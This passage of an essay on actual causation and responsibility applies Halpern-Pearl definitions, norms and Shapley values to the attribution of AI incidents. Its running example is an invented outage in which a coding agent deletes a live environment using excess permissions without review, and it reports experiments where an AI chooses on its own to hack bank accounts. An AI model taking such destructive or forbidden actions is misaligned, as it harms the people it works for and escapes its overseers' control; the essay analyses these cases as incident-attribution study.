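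A is still a but-for cause, but P and R no longer are. With narrower permissions, the deletion would have gone through the release system, and with a reviewer in place, Kiro would have deleted the environment directly. But each missing safeguard is a cause under the original definition. If a reviewer had been present (R = 0), the outage would have happened with P = 1 but not with P = 0, so P is a cause. The same argument works for R.

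The modified definition does not allow that step, since R was actually 1. With R held at 1, changing P does not prevent the outage. But changing P and R together does, and neither change is enough alone, so the pair is a cause and each safeguard is only part of that cause.

The result can change if we learn from the logs that Kiro used the direct route and would have turned to the release system only if that route had failed. This case has the same structure as the Suzy and Billy example. The model now has a variable D for a direct deletion, which requires A and P, and a variable B for a deletion through the release system, which requires A and R but happens only if P is 0. The outage occurs if D or B does. Holding B at its actual value, 0, and narrowing the permissions prevents the outage, so P is a cause by itself. The missing review is neither a cause nor part of one.

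| Stipulated model | But-for causes | Causes, original definition | Causes, modified definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions needed | A, P, R | A, P, R | A, P, R |
| Either missing safeguard enough | A | A, P, R | A, and the pair P with R |
| Either enough, but the direct route was used | A | A, P | A, P |

The middle row shows a problem with relying on the but-for test alone. A company that had neglected both safeguards could truthfully say of each that adding that one alone would not have prevented the outage. An investigator who used only this test would therefore record just the agent's choice, under "algorithm", and miss both of the company's failures.

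Halpern saw advantages in both definitions. The original gives the more natural answer that each factor is a cause, while the modified one distinguishes cases in which both factors were needed from cases in which either was enough. The modified definition seems more useful for preventing a repeat, since AWS can tell from "P with R" that fixing only one safeguard would not have been enough. The original would work almost as well for a database that only lists what was involved.

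### What the verdict depends on

The three versions of the Kiro case differ only in facts about how the system worked. But a modeller also has to choose which variables to include, and *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) treats that choice as partly subjective. It argues that there is no uniquely correct list of variables, but that once someone has picked them, the world determines which equations are right, and one can in principle check the equations by intervening.

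They give the example of a serious traffic accident. A traffic engineer might name the bad road design, an educator the driver's poor training, a sociologist the pub near the highway, and a psychologist the driver's recent breakup. Each answer is reasonable, and a model with suitable variables can support each one. The Kiro model has no variable for Amazon's usage target for the tool, so it cannot show whether the target was a cause.

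Halpern and Pearl, in the 2005 version of *Causes and Explanations*, called this dependence on a model "a feature of our model, not a bug". It shifts the argument to which model better represents what people want to understand, where they think it belongs. Lawyers already argue this way. Halpern and Hitchcock add a test of stability. If the verdict keeps changing as variables are added, an opponent can fairly object to any one model, but if the verdict becomes stable, that is a good reason to accept it.

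Some choices of variable are mistakes, such as choosing two that are logically connected. Saying "hello" is not a cause of saying "hello" loudly, even though the second could not happen without the first. For this reason, A in the Kiro model stands for the agent's choice rather than "a deletion using excess permissions". The longer description would already include P, so it would make no sense to ask what would have happened if the agent had used excess permissions that did not exist.

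What counts as a cause also depends on which values the variables can take. If 80 kilograms of pollutant were needed to kill the fish, the company that dumped 100 was a but-for cause and the company that dumped 60 was not. Under the original definition, the smaller polluter becomes a cause if the larger one could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms, but not if it could only have dumped 0 or 100. Halpern concedes that the right answer is unclear. It seems odd that a company's causal role depends on amounts that the other company never dumped.

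The choice of values can also rule out trivial causes. Halpern and Hitchcock consider a man who dies just before his 80th birthday. If the model's two outcomes are that he dies then or that he goes on living, his birth cannot be a cause of his death, because both outcomes presuppose that he was born. The same reasoning rules out Cost Explorer's existence as a cause of its own outage, because the tool would also have to exist to keep running.

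Amazon's remark that the same issue "could occur with any developer tool" is partly a dispute about alternatives to using Kiro. If an engineer doing the job by hand would also have deleted the environment, then compared with that alternative, handing the job to Kiro made no difference to whether the outage happened, and it fails the but-for test as a cause. But Amazon said only that the issue could occur with other tools, which doesn't show that the outage would have happened without Kiro.

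Even then, the verdict would depend on which variables the model uses. Philosophers discuss a similar case in which a railway engineer flips a switch, sending a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin, so the train arrives either way. In a model with one variable for which track the train takes, flipping the switch is not a cause of its arrival. If "took the left track" and "took the right track" are separate variables, flipping the switch is a cause even under the modified definition, because if "took the left track" is held false and the switch is not flipped, the train is on neither track and does not arrive. Halpern would exclude this situation as abnormal. Halpern and Hitchcock also object to using separate variables, since a train cannot be on both tracks at once.

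Gössler, Sokolsky and Stefani (2017) argue in *Counterfactual Causality from First Principles?* that this sensitivity goes too far, because what caused an event should not depend on how someone describes it. Their example is a lamp controlled by three switches, each with three positions: -1, 0 and 1. The lamp can be described as lighting if at least two switches match, or equivalently as lighting if some position is unused, since three switches leave a position unused exactly when at least two of them match. Suppose the first switch is set to 1 and the others to -1. Under the modified definition, the first switch is not a cause of the light on the "matching" description, but it is a cause on the "unused position" description, where extra variables record which positions are unused.

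Halpern answers that the extra variables describe a different mechanism. This is convincing if they correspond to something physical, such as three relays that each detect an unused position, because then the two lamps are built differently, but the objection stands if the variables are only another way of writing the same formula. Someone modelling an AI incident should therefore be able to say what each intermediate variable refers to in the system, and preferably point to it in a log. Halpern and Hitchcock make a similar point about preemption. To argue that one shot killed a victim and another didn't, a lawyer needs evidence that would be different if the other shot had been the fatal one, such as the side on which the bullet entered. In the invented Kiro case, the equivalent evidence was the log of the direct deletion.

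Gössler and colleagues also doubt that a model drawn up by hand will match the system that failed. They want designers of safety-critical systems to log whatever a later causal analysis would need. The definitions of actual cause are also still in dispute. Liu and Belle (2025), in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, describe the Halpern-Pearl account as perhaps the most popular modern one, but call outcomes that could come about in either of two ways "a common thorn" for such definitions. Halpern himself says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one.

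### Omissions

The missing review raises a further difficulty because it is an omission rather than an action. If an omission can be a cause, there may be no end to an incident's causes. Baltimore (2011), in *Lewis' Modal Realism and Absence Causation*, calls this a major criticism of Lewis's theory and notes that the philosopher Peter Menzies named it "the problem of profligate causation".

Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a version set in a hospital with 100 doctors. Billy has a mild illness, and the one doctor assigned to him forgets to give him his medicine, so he is still ill the next day. Any of the other 99 could have treated him, and he would have recovered if one had, so all 100 omissions pass the but-for test. Likewise, every AWS employee who could have noticed and stopped the deletion, but was busy with something else, would be a cause of the outage.

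One reply is to accept all of them as causes. Lewis could say of the other 99 doctors what he said of the petrol, that they are part of the history but nobody would normally have reason to mention them. This reply is consistent and doesn't make the theory false. But it makes "this was a cause" a very weak claim, and an incident database that recorded every such cause would be useless.

Another reply is to count only actions, as some formal work does. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) starts from a definition of the "primary cause" as the action in a sequence that made the effect true, provided that nothing later undid it. In the paper's example, a power plant's cooling system fails, somebody repairs it, and it fails again. The second failure is the primary cause of the system being down. The first failure and the repair are indirect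 causes, because the first failure made the repair necessary and the repair made the second failure possible.

This approach comes closest to providing one cause by definition. Applied to Kiro, it would presumably select the deletion, since the permissions were already in place. But "primary" here describes a position in a sequence, and the approach still allows for other causes. It also cannot count the absence of a review as a cause, because an absence is not an action in the record. If only actions could be causes, "oversight" would be the wrong label whenever the failure was that nobody checked.

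The third reply is to count an omission as a cause only if it departs from what is normal or required. Only the assigned doctor was supposed to treat Billy, and AWS normally required a second person's approval. This gives sensible answers in both cases, but it relies on a standard that the equations do not contain. Halpern and Hitchcock worry that a modeller could choose the standard to get whatever answer they wanted.

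The choice of variables also favors some causes over others, though less openly. The Kiro model has one variable, R, for the missing review and no variables for the thousands of employees who might have intervened. The simplification is reasonable, but whoever made it had already decided whose inaction was worth considering.

### What equal standing means for a single label

If this view is right, "the permissions caused the outage" and "Kiro's decision caused the outage" are both true in the model where all three conditions were needed. Two databases with different labels for the same event may both be correct. The labels differ in which cause they mention, and the causal facts alone don't settle which one to choose. Similarly, on Lewis's view, the NTSB's decision to name the operator's inattention, and not the software's failure, as the probable cause of the Tempe crash reflected what the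 Board was looking for.

"User error, not AI" differs from a statement that singles out one of several true causes, because it denies that the AI was a cause. It is false in all three stipulated models, since the agent's choice is a but-for cause in each. Amazon could still dispute the models by showing that Kiro never deleted the environment, or that the engineer had independently ordered the same deletion. Those are questions about what happened, which evidence could settle, unlike the question of which true cause deserves to be called "the cause".

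Even if all of an incident's causes have equal standing, a label is still wrong if it names something that was not a cause. "Data" would be wrong for the Kiro outage unless a fault in the data contributed to it, and "oversight" would be wrong in the invented case where the direct route was used, if the missing review was the only failure of oversight.

Causes with equal standing can still differ in importance. Lewis wrote that not all information about an event's causes is of equal worth, and the Halpern-Pearl definition doesn't measure how much a cause contributed, how easily someone could have removed it or how likely it is to do harm again. If it took 120 kilograms of pollutant to kill the fish, a company that dumped 100 and a company that dumped 60 are but-for causes in the same sense, but a regulator could reasonably fine the larger polluter more.

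## The view that norms and purposes pick out one cause

Some hold that people choose among causes systematically, so "oversight" can be the right answer to "What was the cause?" even if the data and the algorithm were causes too. Lewis, by contrast, wrote that he had "nothing to say" about how people single out one cause.

Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, argue that a concept of actual cause that treated every condition alike would add nothing important to the structural equations. Calling one condition the cause adds a suggestion about which one to change. For example, a student who got an F on a test would have avoided it if a lion had eaten her teacher or if she had drunk less the night before, but only the second thought helps her prepare for the next test.

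### Abnormal conditions and voluntary acts

The best-known account of how people pick out one cause comes from law. *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, describes two marks of "the" cause. The first is abnormality. A fire lit with a match also needs oxygen, but oxygen is almost always present, so people name the match as the cause and treat the oxygen as a background condition. If the fire started in a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, they might well name the oxygen instead. The second is a voluntary human act. If a gardener leaves petrol in a shed and an arsonist uses it to start a fire, people say that the arsonist caused the fire and the gardener only made it easier.

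Lipton writes in *Causation Outside the Law* that Hart and Honoré claimed the line between causes and mere conditions is often a matter of fact, not legal policy. Summers draws on recent experimental psychology in *Commonsense Causation in the Law* and concludes that both marks by which Hart and Honoré identify causes are empirically well founded.

*Carter v. Towne* (1870), a case Hart and Honoré discussed, shows how one person's conduct can affect whether another's counts as a cause. As Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues recount in *Causal Superseding*, a seller let a child buy gunpowder. The child's mother and aunt hid it where they knew the child could get at it, and the child found it and was hurt. The court held that the seller was not the cause of the injury, because the women had been negligent. The sale would have been the same if the women had locked the gunpowder away.

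The voluntary-act mark is hard to apply to AI incidents. If only human acts qualify, a coding agent's decision to delete something is a background condition, like the weather, and investigators should look for the person who gave the order or set the permissions. If an agent's choice of means is similar enough to a voluntary act, the agent may be the cause.

### Causes that someone can control

In *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940), the British philosopher R. G. Collingwood held that, for a given person, the cause of an event is whichever of its conditions that person can produce or prevent. His example is a car that stalls on a steep hill. A passer-by explains that a car needs more power to go uphill than to drive on the level, which is true but doesn't help the driver. Then a mechanic opens the bonnet and finds that a loose lead has stopped one cylinder from firing. For the driver, the loose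 lead is the cause, because he can fix it. If he could flatten hills by stamping on them, he could just as well call the hill the cause.

On this account, it is not especially puzzling that an omission can be a cause. In another of Collingwood's examples, seedlings died because nobody watered them, and a gardener could have watered them.

The four labels for AI incidents fit this idea fairly well, since different people often control what each label refers to. Suppose a model misses a tumour on a scan. The developer could have trained it on more varied scans, and the hospital could have required a second reading. The developer and the hospital can each correctly name a different cause, as long as they say whose options are under discussion. But control does not always narrow the choice. Amazon built Kiro, set its permissions and decided who had to approve its changes, so it could have prevented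 the outage by changing any of the three.

### "Rather than what?"

Causal questions also tend to involve a contrast, which is often unstated. Germund Hesslow, a Swedish neuroscientist and philosopher, argued in the 1980s that people who ask for a cause usually want to explain a difference. Someone who asks why a barn burned down may want to know why it burned when the barn next door did not, or why it burned today and not yesterday. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer treated the contrast as part of causation itself. On his account, a complete causal claim has four parts: one thing rather than another caused one outcome rather than another.

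The first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in May 2016, shows how two contrasts can give two correct answers. A truck turned left across the car's path, and the car hit it. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, quote Tesla's explanation that "neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed" the truck's white side against a bright sky, so the brake was not applied. Two people could then ask:

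- Why did the car fail to brake for this truck, when Autopilot brakes for many other vehicles? The software did not detect a white trailer against a bright sky. This fits the label "algorithm".
- Why did this missed detection end in a death, when drivers can often correct such an error in time? The driver did not brake either. This fits "oversight".

The two answers are compatible because they explain different contrasts. Either can still be wrong. The driver's inattention, for example, would be a bad answer to the first question because it has nothing to do with why the software brakes on other occasions. An incident record would therefore be easier to check if it stated the contrast it was explaining instead of only giving a label.

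However, a contrast doesn't guarantee a single answer. Kiro's change apparently differed from an ordinary change at AWS in both its permissions and its lack of a second approval. The contrast also doesn't determine which question an editor should ask.

### Ranking causes by normality

Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) formalized abnormality in *Graded Causation and Defaults*. They ordered the possible worlds of a structural-equation model by how normal they are, where a world is an assignment of values to the model's variables. "Normal" covers both what usually happens and what is supposed to happen according to morality, law, a company's policies or a machine's design. The ordering leaves the equations unchanged and affects only which possibilities count, and how much.

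For Halpern and Hitchcock, a "witness" for a factor is a world in which that factor is different and the outcome does not occur. They add the condition that a factor is a cause only if it has a witness at least as normal as the actual world. They also make causation a matter of degree by ranking causes according to their most normal witnesses, so that the best cause is the one with the most normal witness.

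An invented example shows how the norm can change the result. A shop's chatbot tells a customer about a refund policy that the shop abolished last year, and the customer loses money. There are three variables:

- S = 1 if the chatbot's source documents include an outdated page.
- N = 1 if no employee checks the answer before the customer sees it.
- H = 1 if the customer loses money.

The equation is H = S and N, and all three variables equal 1 in the actual case. In the witness for S, the page is up to date, so the customer loses nothing even though nobody checks the answer. In the witness for N, the page is outdated, but an employee corrects the answer.

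Suppose the shop's rules require staff to keep every page current, and nobody expects employees to check individual answers. In the witness for S, the page is current, as the rules require, so this witness is more normal than what happened. In the witness for N, the page is still outdated and an employee makes an unusual check, so this witness is less normal than what happened and does not count. The outdated page is therefore the only cause, and the label is "data".

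Suppose instead that the documents are an archive, where everyone expects old pages, and that an employee must approve every answer. The ranking reverses and the label becomes "oversight", although the events and the equation are the same.

| Norms in force | Outdated page | Missing check | Best cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages must be current, no check expected | Cause | Not a cause | Outdated page |
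| Old pages are normal, check required | Not a cause | Cause | Missing check |
| Pages must be current and check required | Cause | Cause | Neither ranks higher |
| Old pages are normal, no check expected | Not a cause | Not a cause | None |

The third row is probably the most common kind of AI incident, and the method doesn't select one cause for it. Each witness repairs a different violation, so under Halpern and Hitchcock's guidelines the two worlds are incomparable unless there is a special reason to treat one violation as more serious.

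The last row is stranger because the customer's loss depended on both conditions, yet neither counts as a cause, since both were normal. An anonymous referee raised a similar worry about the paper. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that equal treatment belongs in the equations, which still show this dependence, while actual causation is selective by nature. The reply is consistent, but a database that used this definition would list no cause when an accepted practice turned out to be dangerous, and people may most need to learn from those incidents.

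The same method can represent opposite opinions about omissions. In another of the paper's examples, a homeowner goes on holiday in hot weather, a neighbour does not water her flowers, and they die. Someone who thinks that omissions never cause anything can rank not acting as more normal than acting. Someone who thinks the neighbour's omission is a cause only if the neighbour had promised to water the flowers can change the ranking when there was a promise. Halpern and Hitchcock wanted this flexibility. Their method can be used to identify exactly where people disagree, but they leave it to others to argue about which norms ought to matter.

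### How people choose causes in experiments

Psychologists have found that norms affect which causes people name. In an experiment by Knobe and Fraser, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left. Hitchcock and Knobe report that participants rated the claim that Professor Smith caused the problem at 5.2 on average, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Other participants rated the same claim about the assistant at 2.8.

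Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment in 2010 and found a smaller effect. Halpern and Hitchcock report average ratings of 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. In a version where professors were allowed to take pens, the professor's rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, though the assistant's actions were the same.

Kominsky and colleagues studied this second change, in which one person's violation lowers another's causal rating. In one experiment, 120 people read about Billy and Suzy, who log in to a company computer at the same time and so cause it to delete some emails. Suzy's average causal rating was 4.12 out of 7 when both were permitted to log in, but 2.13 when Billy was breaking a rule by doing so. Billy's violation also lowered her rating, from 4.27 to 2.90, when the deletion was good because the emails contained viruses. This makes it less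 likely that people were simply trying to excuse her.

Their explanation is that people imagine Billy obeying the rule, in which case Suzy's login would not have been enough to delete anything. If so, the effect should disappear when either person's action is enough by itself. An experiment with 240 people confirmed this prediction using a motion detector. Billy's violation lowered Suzy's rating from 4.11 to 2.46 when it took two people to set off the detector, but only from 4.62 to 4.53 when one person was enough.

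Icard, Kominsky and Knobe proposed a more general model in 2017, which Gill, Kominsky and colleagues describe in *Inflated inflation and superseded supersession*. In this model, people imagine some of the ways things could have gone, and norms affect which ones they imagine. The model predicts that the effect of one factor's norm violation on causal judgments depends on whether another factor also violates a norm. *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment* (Gill, Kominsky and colleagues, 2021) found support for this prediction in studies of 1,000 and 3,000 people.

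This matters for a dispute like "user error, not AI". Readers who learn that a user broke a rule may see the software as less of a cause, even if it behaved exactly as it would have for a user who broke no rules.

Awad and colleagues found something similar for automated cars, but in their studies it mattered whether the other driver was human. They described crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while two drivers shared control, one driving and the other ready to step in. They analysed responses to these shared-control cases from 786, 382 and 586 people in three studies. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver about equally whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the human. In the first study, a machine that was driving had an average rating of 68.0 if its backup was another machine and 57.2 if its backup was a human,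 although the mistakes were the same.

People rated humans and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of machines do not explain the difference. The difference fits Hart and Honoré's idea that human acts have a special status as causes. The difference did not appear in the third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

### Experiments with AI agents

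Experiments with AI agents suggest that people also care about who chose the harmful method. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. In the first, 50 people read that a user had asked the system to make money and that it had chosen hacking by itself. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the AI at 80 as a cause and the user at 42. In the second, one group read that the user had told the system to hack the accounts. That group rated the user at 82 and the AI at 62, though the AI still did the hacking.

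However, people judged humans and AI systems differently. In a third experiment, an AI asked a human to make money, and the human decided to hack the accounts. The human received an average rating above 92, while an AI that had made the same decision received about 80.

The other two experiments show that these ratings depend on who else appears in the story. In one, the developer had skipped security tests before releasing the system. People rated the developer about as highly as the AI, and they rated the user significantly lower than in the version with no developer. In the other, the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. People then rated the user 25, compared with 51 when the AI was a single system. A detailed technical description in an incident report could therefore make the user seem less important without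 adding any fact about the user.

These participants were British and American volunteers judging invented stories. Earlier results are mixed. According to Carro and Lagnado's review, Mei and colleagues found in 2025 that people blamed humans less than automated cars, while Qiao and colleagues found that year that people judged humans and AI systems about equally in healthcare.

### When the norms are unwritten or disputed

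The normality view plausibly explains why the NTSB named the operator as the probable cause of the Tempe crash. The Board expected a test vehicle's software to fail sometimes, while the operator's phone use broke Uber's rules. So an attentive operator would have been more normal than what happened, but flawless software would not have been. Someone who thinks any car on a public road should recognise a pedestrian could accept every fact in the Board's report and still name the software as the cause.

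Norms for AI systems are often less clear than a rule against using a phone. Suppose a speech-recognition model fails on a rare dialect. The developer may say that every dataset has such gaps and that the customer should have tested the model before deploying it. The customer may reply that a product sold for a language should work for its dialects. The developer names deployment as the cause and the customer names data, even though they agree about what the training data contained.

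Permissions raise the same problem. A company may think it normal for an agent to have all of its operator's permissions, as AWS reportedly did, while a security engineer may think the agent should have only the permissions its task requires.

What usually happens in human review can differ from what is supposed to happen. A reviewer who approves hundreds of AI outputs a day without reading them may be breaking a rule that almost everyone in the job breaks. The missing scrutiny is then abnormal under the rule but normal in practice. Hitchcock and Knobe think that people combine both kinds of norm into a single judgement of how normal something is. That may well be how people think, but it gives two investigators no way to agree on how much weight each kind should get.

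It is also harder to establish who knew about an unwritten norm. *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* (Güver and Kneer, 2025) cites experiments by Kirfel and Phillips in which people did not rate someone who unknowingly broke a norm as more of a cause than someone who obeyed it. Colleagues could therefore be less likely to name an engineer's decision as the cause if it broke an informal rule about permissions that the engineer had not heard of.

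### Does this turn causes into blame?

If norms select the cause, a causal finding may be little more than blame in technical language. Halpern and Hitchcock accept that their account makes actual causation partly subjective and value-laden. They answer that anyone seeking objectivity should look to the equations, and that people use actual causation mainly to assign responsibility after the fact.

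Norms also seem to matter when nobody is to blame. Hitchcock and Knobe gave 3,422 people, including 327 philosophers, a story about a machine that short-circuits if two wires touch its battery at once. The black wire is supposed to touch the battery and the red wire is not. When both did, people rated the red wire 4.9 out of 7 as a cause and the black wire 2.7, although people don't blame wires. In another story, a doctor breaks hospital policy by approving a drug that a pharmacist has also approved, and the patient recovers. People rated the doctor 3.9 as a cause of this good outcome and the pharmacist 2.5.

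Hitchcock and Knobe argue that such choices make sense because the abnormal factor is usually the best one to change. Someone could prevent the short circuit by moving the black wire instead, but the rest of the machine was designed with that wire in place, and moving it might break something else. A fix that restores normal conditions is also more likely to work next time.

Güver and Kneer found that norms can mislead people too. Their first experiment used a story, based on a real accident, in which a man's cigarette ignites coloured powder at a music festival and people are injured. In one version, the festival had banned smoking. In another, it had asked everyone to wear a green cap for a world record attempt, and the man did not wear his. People rated him as more of a cause in both versions than in a version with no rule. The effect was large for the smoking ban (a standardised difference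 of 1.01) and moderate for the cap rule (0.45).

The cap had nothing to do with the fire. When other participants saw the versions with and without a rule side by side, the effect of the cap rule almost vanished (0.04), while the effect of the smoking ban remained considerable (0.70). Güver and Kneer conclude that people sometimes want to blame a rule-breaker and exaggerate the person's causal role to justify the blame. Their result also suggests that an investigator who finds that a company skipped some paperwork can imagine the same incident with the paperwork complete, and drop the missing paperwork from the list of causes if nothing would have changed.

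Defenders of selection can reply that the norm should be written down before anyone names the cause. Halpern and Hitchcock say their analysis of the pen case works only because the department had already stated who could take pens. If its only rule had been "don't cause problems", nobody could have told whether the professor broke it without first deciding whether he caused the problem. Rules such as "use the system responsibly" or "the model must be safe" have much the same defect. A rule that two people must approve any deletion in a live system avoids this defect, because an outsider can check the log for both approvals.

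When the norm is a rule requiring approval, people can check the choice of cause even if they dislike the rule. They can see whether the rule existed before the incident, whether someone broke it, and whether the harm would still have happened if everyone had obeyed it. The conclusion that the missing approval was the most abnormal cause, given this rule, is then a claim about the incident as well as the rule.

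A written norm can still be unfair, particularly if a company writes the norms for its own product. If the terms of use require customers to verify every output, almost any failure involves a violation by a customer. The philosopher Jonathan Livengood raised a related question: what if the neighbour who promised to water the flowers is known to be unreliable? Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that people would see the neighbour as less of a cause, and would put some of the causal responsibility on the homeowner for choosing such a person. Similarly, if a developer warns customers that its model often makes mistakes, people may see the developer as less of a cause and put some of the responsibility on the customers who chose the model.

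## The view that responsibility comes in degrees

Ranking causes by abnormality can end in a tie, as it did when the shop broke its rule about keeping pages current and skipped a required check. Some researchers would instead score every factor by how much it mattered. This avoids having to break the tie and distinguishes a factor that hardly mattered from one that decided the outcome. But the two best-known ways of calculating these scores measure different things and can give very different results for the same incident.

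### How far a factor was from being decisive

Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, a factor either is a cause or is not. Chockler and Halpern refine this definition in *Responsibility and Blame*, using an election as an example. If Mr. B beats Mr. G by 11 votes to 0, each of the 11 voters is a cause of the victory, yet each seems less responsible than if the result had been 6 to 5.

Under this definition, a factor that is not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. A cause has a degree of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this factor alone.

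- At 6 to 5, any one of Mr. B's voters could have reversed the result by switching. So k is 0, and each of the six has a degree of 1.
- At 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch first, which makes the vote 6 to 5. So k is 5, and each of the 11 has a degree of 1/6.

The degrees add up to 6 in the close election and to 11/6 in the other. Each degree describes how close a single voter was to being decisive, not that voter's share of a total. Since six voters can all be decisive at once, the degrees need not add up to 1.

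Chockler and Halpern define "blame" separately, as the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected before acting, given what they knew or ought to have known. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

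A database editor who doesn't know how a system worked could use a similar average. In the three earlier models of the Kiro outage, the missing review has degrees of responsibility of 1, 1/2 and 0. An editor who thought the three models equally likely could record an expected degree of 1/2.

*Responsibility Analysis by Abstract Interpretation* (Deng and Cousot, 2019) defines responsibility in software without degrees. Each run of a program has exactly one responsible party, the one who made the first free choice that guaranteed the outcome. In the paper's example, a user can read a file only if two administrators approve, and both refuse. Chockler and Halpern's definition gives each refusal a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Deng and Cousot hold only the first administrator responsible, because the first refusal already guaranteed that the user could not read the file. This rule is clear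 and suits their purpose of deciding whose permissions to restrict. In an incident review, however, it leaves out the second administrator, whose refusal would have blocked access on its own.

Courts don't always reduce a person's liability to match their degree of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern point out that when two people's rocks hit a bottle together and break it, American law often lets the owner recover its full value from either of them, although each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

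They also found their definition too coarse in some cases. It gives a degree of 1 both to the only voter in a 1 to 0 election and to each of the 100 winning voters in a 100 to 99 election, although each of those 100 might fairly say that many others voted the same way. They suggested using the Shapley value to separate such cases.

### Shares that add up

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides what a group has earned among its members. Start with none of the factors present, add them one at a time in a random order, and note how much the outcome changes as each one arrives. A factor's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. If there are n factors, and v(S) is the outcome when only the factors in the set S are present, the value of factor i is the sum, over every set S that leaves i out, of

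|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i.

*Who's responsible?* (Yona, Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) sets out that this is the only division that meets four conditions. A factor that never changes anything gets zero. The values add up to the whole outcome. Two factors with identical effects get the same value. If an outcome is the sum of two parts, a factor's value for the whole is the sum of its values for the parts.

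If the starting point is that everyone votes for Mr. G, each voter in the 11 to 0 election gets 1/11 and each winning voter in the 6 to 5 election gets 1/6. The voter in the 1 to 0 election gets 1, while each winning voter in the 100 to 99 election gets 1/100. The degree of responsibility did not distinguish between these last two cases.

The two measures look quite different when applied to the stipulated models of the Kiro outage. A stands for the agent's choice to delete the environment, P for the excess permissions, and R for the missing review.

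| Stipulated model | Degrees of responsibility (A, P, R) | Shapley values (A, P, R) |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions needed | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Either missing safeguard enough | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Either enough, but the direct route was used | 1, 1 or 1/2, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

In the last row, the Shapley value gives the missing review 1/6 even though the deletion happened by a different route from the one a reviewer would have guarded. The calculation depends only on which combinations of conditions end in an outage, and these combinations are the same as in the row above. Shapley values calculated this way therefore can't account for preemption. The "1 or 1/2" depends on whether the modeller allows a world in which the direct route is blocked and the backup route also fails without explanation.

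### A data change and an algorithm change

For an AI system, the appeal of Shapley values is clearest when the outcome is an amount, such as an error rate. Suppose a company retrains a model on new data, replaces its learning algorithm at the same time, and sees the error rate rise from 2 to 15 percent. Its engineers then test all four combinations:

| | Old algorithm | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
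| Old data | 2% | 5% |
| New data | 4% | 15% |

Going back to the old data would cut the error rate from 15 to 5 percent, a drop of 10 points. Going back to the old algorithm instead would cut it to 4 percent, a drop of 11. These drops add up to 21 points, but the error rate rose by only 13, so attributing 10 points to the data and 11 to the algorithm would count part of the rise twice.

Adding each change to the old system separately gives the opposite problem. The new data alone adds 2 points and the new algorithm alone adds 3, which leaves 8 of the 13 points unexplained because they appear only when both changes are present.

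The Shapley value averages each change's contribution over the two orders. The data change adds 2 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so it gets 6. The algorithm change adds 3 or 11, so it gets 7, and the two values add up to 13.

The four conditions show that the rise has three parts: 2 points due to the data alone, 3 due to the algorithm alone and 8 due to the combination. The data gets all of the first part and the algorithm all of the second, because the other factor makes no difference there. Neither change produces any of the third part without the other, so the two are interchangeable there and each gets 4 points. The totals are therefore 6 points for the data and 7 for the algorithm.

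Suppose the error rate with both changes had been 7 percent. The new data then adds 2 points whichever algorithm is in use, and the new algorithm adds 3 points whichever data is in use. Undoing either change lowers the error rate by the amount that change added, and the two amounts add up to the 5-point rise. This additive case has a natural split that doesn't depend on choosing a rule.

### Why interaction removes the natural split

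Geneticists argued over the same problem long before anyone applied it to machine learning, when they asked how much of a trait comes from genes and how much from the environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, Lewontin (2006) compared two pairs of workmen building a wall. If both men in a pair lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick makes no sense. Lewontin concluded that when causes interact, it is "conceptually impossible" to assign amounts to the causes of an individual event.

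In some physics cases, causal responsibility does divide. Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity, and notes that the question makes sense in classical physics. One law gives the gravitational force and another gives the electrical force. Each can be calculated separately, and the two forces add. The 7 percent case is like the particle, while most of the rise in the 15 percent case is like the wall with one bricklayer.

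Lewontin's argument still applies to the Shapley value, which is a consistent rule for dividing the 8 joint points. No experiment on the system could show that 4 of them really belong to the data. Another rule could divide them in proportion to what each change did alone, which would also account for all 13 points but give 5.2 to the data and 7.8 to the algorithm.

The division also discards information that engineers need. A second company might have error rates of 2 percent with neither change, 8 percent with the new data, 9 percent with the new algorithm and 15 percent with both. The effects of its two changes are additive, and their Shapley values are again 6 and 7. But going back to the old data would lower this company's error rate by 6 points, compared with 10 at the first company. An engineer could work out that reduction from the four error rates but not from the two Shapley values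 alone.

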